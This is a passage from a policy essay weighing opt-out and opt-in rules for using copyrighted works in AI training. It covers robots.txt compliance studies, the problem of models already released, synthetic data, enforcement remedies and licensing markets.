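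Professionals also make mistakes when opting out. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in January 2026 that their robots.txt files contained "a lot of typos", as Tobitt reports. Cloudflare found in 2025 that 7.8% of the robots.txt files on leading domains disallowed GPTBot but only 5.6% mentioned Google-Extended. At least a quarter of the owners who had refused OpenAI therefore had no rule for Google-Extended. Some may have left it out on purpose, but Cloudflare suspects that many wanted to refuse training and didn't know they needed more than one rule.

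CCIA's description of the cost as negligible is about right for a Cloudflare customer with one website. The customer turns on a free setting, and Cloudflare adds new crawlers to the block list as they appear. The block also covers whatever the customer publishes on the site later, so they don't have to opt out each new piece, though only on that site.

The Tony Blair Institute is more candid about the difficulties, describing robots.txt as "neither accessible nor understandable to many" and conceding that keeping registry entries up to date could take an unreasonable amount of work. It wants technology companies to provide one-click tools for people without technical skills. It also expects the AI agents that search for copies to maintain the registry entries and ask other websites to take the copies down. Such agents could do most of the clerical work.

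The institute also proposes that developers check for opt-outs every time they use data for training. This would give creators a later deadline, since they could opt out after a crawler had copied their work, as long as they did so before the next training run.

None of these tools helps someone who doesn't know there is anything to opt out of. An illustrator who has never heard of robots.txt is unlikely to use an AI agent to opt out. She would need a company or a lawmaker to change what happens when she does nothing.

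### When silence can fairly count as consent

Some companies have already made that change. Carbonmade, a portfolio host in the study by Liu and colleagues, refused two AI crawlers on behalf of every artist it hosted. ArtStation, a far more popular host, refused none. Artists couldn't edit robots.txt on either service, so the blocking rates didn't depend on what they wanted. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Pushes AI Companies To Pay For Publishers' Content* (2026) describes a newer default that will block AI training on pages with advertising from 15 September 2026. Blocking rates will increasingly depend on Cloudflare's decisions as well as those of site owners.

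Defaults this powerful need some justification. Newton-Rex's examples of acceptable opt-outs do fairly well on his two tests, harmlessness and a clear chance to refuse. British employers must tell workers when they enrol them in a pension, and the savings belong to the workers. Marketing emails are a nuisance, but each one should offer a way to unsubscribe. Organ donation is more contentious, but the organs are taken after death, and governments can publicise the rule to everyone it covers.

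Pensions also show that low take-up doesn't by itself make an opt-out unfair. Governments chose automatic enrolment because few workers would leave, and its supporters consider it a success. Fairness depends on who benefits from the inertia. If Newton-Rex is right about competition from AI, a creator who forgets to opt out helps to train a rival. Someone who thinks one more song in a training set does the songwriter no noticeable harm will be less troubled by the default.

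Inertia would also affect an opt-in scheme. Many of the artists who told DACS they would license their work for money would presumably never answer the email making the offer, and both they and the developer would lose out. Missing an opt-out is more serious, though, because the artist's work has already been used, whereas an artist who misses a licensing offer can usually accept a later one.

Whether creators can get a clear chance to refuse depends on who runs the scheme. AudioSparx and Udemy knew who their members were and could have sent several reminders or left the opt-out open permanently. A developer that crawls the open web often doesn't know who owns the work it copies, and Article 4 doesn't require it to contact anyone before training.

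## Making an opt-out take effect, and the opt-in alternative

Even if a novelist opts out every copy of her book, developers who follow the scheme will leave it out of future training runs only. The models they have already trained on it stay as they are. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in response to the whole dataset, so no single part of the model contains the novel. A developer can delete the book from the dataset in seconds, but the only sure way to remove its influence from the model is to train the model again without it.

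### Models already in use

Newton-Rex illustrates the delay with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, released it in March 2023 and was still offering it in November 2024, when he wrote his paper. If the novelist had opted out in September 2022, a model trained on her book could have come out six months later and stayed available for at least 20 months. She could not have used OpenAI's crawler control to opt out then, because the company did not introduce it until 2023.

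The Tony Blair Institute replies that consumers rarely use old models, citing GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which was unavailable a couple of years later. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT too. When a company runs a model on its own servers, the delay before an opt-out takes effect is therefore usually a few years, which can matter a great deal to someone's career. In the TED talk *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*, Newton-Rex (2024) describes Kelly McKernan, a Nashville artist whose income fell by 33% after a developer trained a popular image model on a dataset that included McKernan's work. One artist's experience can't show how much of the loss the model caused, but waiting for the model to fall out of use would not have helped McKernan much.

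The institute's reply doesn't work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw them. A law could stop companies from selling services based on such a model, but it could not delete the copies people already have.

Newton-Rex also objects that a new opt-out scheme implicitly forgives earlier copying, since no scheme has made companies retrain their existing models from scratch. But lawmakers could write a scheme that leaves claims about past copying intact. Such claims can be expensive. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit.

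### Synthetic data

A developer can retire a model and still use its output to train new ones. For example, a company could train a music model on a songwriter's recordings, generate a million songs with it and train a second model on those songs. If the songwriter then opted out, the company could delete her recordings but keep the million songs. A search of the second model's dataset would find none of her work. Newton-Rex says no AI company has ever recreated its synthetic data because of an opt-out.

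Newton-Rex doesn't try to measure how much of one songwriter's influence survives this process, and the amount is probably tiny. The problem is clearer for a whole profession, because if every session guitarist opted out tomorrow, developers would still have plenty of synthetic guitar music to train on.

In his TED talk, a month before the paper, Newton-Rex recommended synthetic data as one way to build a model without infringing copyright. During the UK consultation, he described training on the output of unlicensed models as a way of laundering copyright. The two views are compatible if the synthetic data comes from a properly licensed model, but he didn't add that condition in the talk. He also accepted that existing law might not forbid training on unlicensed models' output, so an opt-in rule that covered only direct copying would have the same gap.

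### Whether crawlers obey

An opt-out also has no effect if crawlers ignore it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they comply, using a busy website at Duke University. The researchers posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and the strictest told most bots to stay off every page. A bot that obeyed this version would fetch only robots.txt, so they measured the share of each bot's requests that went to that file.

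Under the complete ban, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all scored 100%. PerplexityBot scored 20%, Applebot 4%, and Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, 3%. But only 30.5% of GPTBot's requests complied with a milder version that left one section of the site open.

The Applebot result is doubtful because Liu and colleagues found that Applebot and six other major crawlers, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, obeyed robots.txt on test sites the researchers ran. Any program can also call itself Applebot, and Kim and colleagues warn that impostors may explain some of the violations they saw. Both teams found that Bytespider ignored the file. Liu and colleagues also found that 20 of the 23 third-party crawlers they looked at never fetched robots.txt.

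Industry figures look worse, but they cover more than training. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3%. TollBit sells bot monitoring and licensing, so it has a reason to publicise violations. Its figures for the first half of 2026, reported by PPC Land (2026), concern page fetchers, which load a page when a chatbot user asks a question. About 15% of the fetchers it identified reached pages that European sites had disallowed. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher because a person requested the page, while Anthropic says all its bots obey the file. TollBit counts any visit to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the company's policy.

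Opting out of chatbot answers can also take a long time to work. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting bot different details, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. They could use the details in an answer to identify the bot that had supplied it. Blocking bots, or even taking a site offline, did little to stop chatbots from repeating content that a search engine or AI company had already indexed.

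For training, the best evidence is fairly encouraging about the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic identify by name, but it is less informative about data from other sources. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that robots.txt only restricts direct scraping. A developer that obeys the file can still get the same page from somebody else's dataset.

### Remedies and enforcement

During the UK consultation, Newton-Rex proposed that when someone opts out, developers should immediately retire every model that uses the work, along with any synthetic data those models produced and any models trained on that data. He also proposed that developers that ignored an opt-out should face large fines for each work. He knew this would require a lot of retraining, and he gave the cost as a reason to insist on permission from the start.

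The cost is so high largely because developers would have to act on each opt-out immediately. If thousands of people opted out every week, a developer would have to withdraw its models almost as soon as it released them. A slower remedy could be affordable. Developers could check for opt-outs at each training run, as the Tony Blair Institute proposes, and a law could limit how long a company may sell a model after training it, perhaps to two years. The novelist would still have to wait for her opt-out to take full effect, but no longer than that limit.

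CCIA would rather rely on ordinary legal liability. It argues that once a practical opt-out standard exists, developers will have little reason to risk a lawsuit over opted-out works when they can use other data. Its second choice is a regulator that checks how each developer has implemented the opt-out. *Putting GenAI on Notice* notes that following robots.txt is voluntary and that ignoring it is not clearly illegal. Lawmakers could change that, and under the EU's Article 4 a valid reservation already removes the developer's permission to copy.

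A rights holder can't sue over copying she doesn't know about. Newton-Rex wants developers to publish the web addresses they used and the dates they visited them. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that developers keep these records anyway, because they will want them for the next model. The Tony Blair Institute worries that hosting tens of billions of addresses would be expensive for small developers. It suggests a tool that lets people check whether a developer's software would have been allowed to scrape a given page. That would be cheaper, but it would show only what the software was allowed to collect, which may differ from what the developer collected.

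Legislation could therefore fix much of what Newton-Rex complains about here: ignored signals, secret datasets, and models that stay on sale indefinitely. It could also restrict synthetic data, provided developers record which model produced it. But neither it nor an opt-in law could recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

### The debate with Andrew Gass

Newton-Rex concludes that the law should require AI developers to get permission, because opt-outs don't work. In April 2025, he debated Andrew Gass, a lawyer who represented five technology companies in copyright cases, at a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) event. WIPO (2025) asked them whether copyright exceptions with opt-outs were practicable. According to PYMNTS's *Opt-Out Flops Out At WIPO Meeting on AI and IP* (2025), they mostly agreed that opt-outs were impracticable, but Gass rejected the idea that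 developers need permission.

Gass objected that there is too much training data for a developer to search reliably for every copy of every opted-out work. PYMNTS reports that Meta trained its Llama 4 model on "32 million tokens, or roughly 30 trillion words", which cannot be right. A token is a piece of text that a model processes, usually a little shorter than a word, so 32 million tokens would fill only a few hundred books. The token figure was presumably meant to be in the trillions, like the 14.8 trillion that Gass gave for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

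He compared these numbers with the New York Times archive, which he put at 5.5 billion words over 100 years. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 7.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of DeepSeek's total. This supports Gass's point that no single publisher could supply enough text. It also suggests that a developer could leave out almost any one publisher and still have enough, although a newspaper archive may be much more useful than the same amount of ordinary web text.

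Gass also argued that AI companies analyse works to extract facts and patterns that copyright doesn't protect. On that view, the failure of opt-outs is a reason to allow training without them. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise supported a broad exception in the UK consultation. Newton-Rex's evidence that opt-outs fail supports his position over theirs only if creators are entitled to refuse the use of their work.

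### Learning, copying and competition

The Tony Blair Institute doubts that they are. It says that people use what they learn from the news in their jobs without paying the newspaper again, and that Tracey Emin owed Louise Bourgeois no payment for the inspiration she found at the Tate. It argues that barring commercial models from learning from the open web would be close to barring people from profiting from what they read there.

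Newton-Rex answers in the TED talk that artists expect other people to learn from them, and that someone often pays for the books and lessons. He says AI companies make multiple copies of artists' works and build products that compete with those works on an enormous scale, such as image generators that together produce an estimated 2.5 million images a day.

Newton-Rex's best legal argument, at least in Britain, concerns copying. The institute concedes that the UK's exception for non-commercial research would hardly have been necessary if the law already allowed copying for analysis. Others accept that the law is uncertain and want to change it. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training, because AI systems can process works far faster and more cheaply than people.

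Competition is a weaker basis for requiring consent. Newton-Rex cites research by the freelance platform Upwork, which found that generative AI had reduced demand for freelance writing tasks by 8%. But a copywriter can lose work to a chatbot that was never trained on her writing. Licensing her writing would give her a say over its use and perhaps some money, but a fully licensed chatbot would still compete with her.

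### Training abroad

Developers might also respond to an opt-in law by training somewhere else. The Tony Blair Institute points to Japan and Singapore, which have more permissive rules, and CCIA warns that even an opt-out law could drive developers out of the UK if the required checks were onerous. The institute acknowledges that computing power, energy prices and a shortage of talent also keep developers away. When a member of the Lords committee raised this concern, Newton-Rex said he was "perfectly fine" with putting off companies that had stolen creators' work.

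The more awkward problem for Newton-Rex is that creators may gain little if developers leave the UK. EIP's *Sustainable models* explains that in Getty Images v Stability AI, the court found that importing a model trained on copyright works into the UK was not an infringement. A company could therefore train a model abroad on British novels and sell it in Britain. This gap would weaken a British opt-out law as well as an opt-in one. Parliament could close it by applying its rules to imported models, but the institute thinks this might keep the most advanced AI tools out of the country.

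### Can developers license enough?

Newton-Rex argues that licensing is practical and that AI companies simply don't want to do it. He told the Lords committee that AI companies had signed at least 30 very large deals before 2025, and that HarperCollins was licensing books at $5,000 each. He also said that Stability AI licensed 800,000 songs in return for a share of revenue while he worked there. Fairly Trained had certified 18 companies by October 2024, including a voice company that licensed individual voices and a music company with more than 40 licensed catalogues.

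Tech Policy Press also reports a fee of $5,000 per book for the HarperCollins deal, which let Microsoft use some nonfiction titles for three years. Fortune (2024) reports $2,500 per book, which is most likely the author's half of the fee.

The 800,000 songs almost certainly came from AudioSparx, so one of Newton-Rex's main examples of workable licensing included the kind of opt-out he objects to.

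These examples show that developers can build useful products with licensed data, but not that licensing could supply enough text for the largest models. Common Corpus, a public-domain collection that he recommends, had 500 billion words in the version he cited, less than a twentieth of the text that Gass said DeepSeek used. At 100,000 words a book, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 111 million books, and licensing all of them at HarperCollins's price would cost some $550 billion for three years. Nobody would pay book prices for ordinary web pages, and revenue sharing avoids the upfront bill, but developers would still need agreements covering a vast number of owners.

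The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that developers could not train the most advanced language models on licensed and public-domain material alone. Newton-Rex predicted in the TED talk that licensing would slow companies down at first but eventually lead to equally capable models. He had little evidence for this, since none of the companies he described in the talk had built a general-purpose model on the scale of GPT-4. Sag adds that impracticality doesn't settle whether unlicensed training is fair use, and it doesn't settle whether such training is fair to creators either.

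By 2026 the market was much larger, but most of the visible money went to big companies. Quartz (2026) put News Corp's deal at about $50 million a year and Reddit's agreements at $203 million in total, and found that prices varied by orders of magnitude. In June, Media and the Machine counted 48 deals in news, 16 in music and audio, and 12 in images and video. Deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 18 in 2025, with 34 projected for 2026. Developers increasingly want fresh articles for their chatbots to consult, so the growth in deals is only partial evidence that developers will pay for training data.

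### Small creators and collective licences

Weinberg (2024) argues that the large deals could leave small creators worse off, because media companies will take most of the money. He also expects the deals to make it harder for small AI developers to enter the market. Newton-Rex says the companies that license all their data are mostly small start-ups, which often do so through revenue shares.

The other witnesses at the Lords committee were less confident about individual creators. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency said deals tended to involve large developers and publishers, and many creators could not yet reach the market. Her agency was planning an opt-in collective licence for text, which authors could join without negotiating individually. Reema Selhi said no AI company had been willing to pay for DACS's bank of about 200,000 images, probably because they could get the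 pictures free elsewhere. That supports Newton-Rex's view that free data holds the market back, but it doesn't show how much companies would buy if the law required them to pay.

The Tony Blair Institute thinks that small rights holders on the web will need automatic licensing, because arranging each deal would cost more than the deal is worth. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for automated consent and payment, because site owners can use robots.txt to state a preference but not to negotiate a licence. Sag is sceptical of collective schemes. He argues that no reliable method can trace which works influenced a model's output, so a collecting body could not pay people according to use and would mostly reward large rights holders that already have deals.

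*Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) proposes combining an opt-out with a levy on AI providers. Creators who stayed in, knowingly or not, could then receive some payment without a separate agreement for every work, much as they might under the Australian option built on collecting societies.

### Downstream copies under an opt-in rule

Under an opt-in rule, a developer that finds a choir's recording of Newton-Rex's music and can't tell who wrote the piece would have to leave the recording out, just as Meta would have to leave out the photographed score. The rule would also exclude recordings by people who would have agreed to their use. A developer that ignored robots.txt might ignore this rule too.

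Developers could avoid much of this investigation by training only on material from suppliers they have contracts with. But the suppliers may not own everything they sell. The Tony Blair Institute notes that a film can involve hundreds of rights holders, and that it is often almost impossible to establish whether its owner may license it for AI training. Selhi described the same problem with pictures, which appear on book covers and in other people's photographs. DACS had not joined the planned collective licence because it couldn't tell where the images in a training set would come from.

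The choir could make a similar mistake by licensing its recording to a music developer without asking Newton-Rex. The developer would have a contract, but Newton-Rex's composition would still be in the training set without his consent. Under an opt-in rule he would at least have a claim for infringement, but he could bring it only if he found out about the recording.
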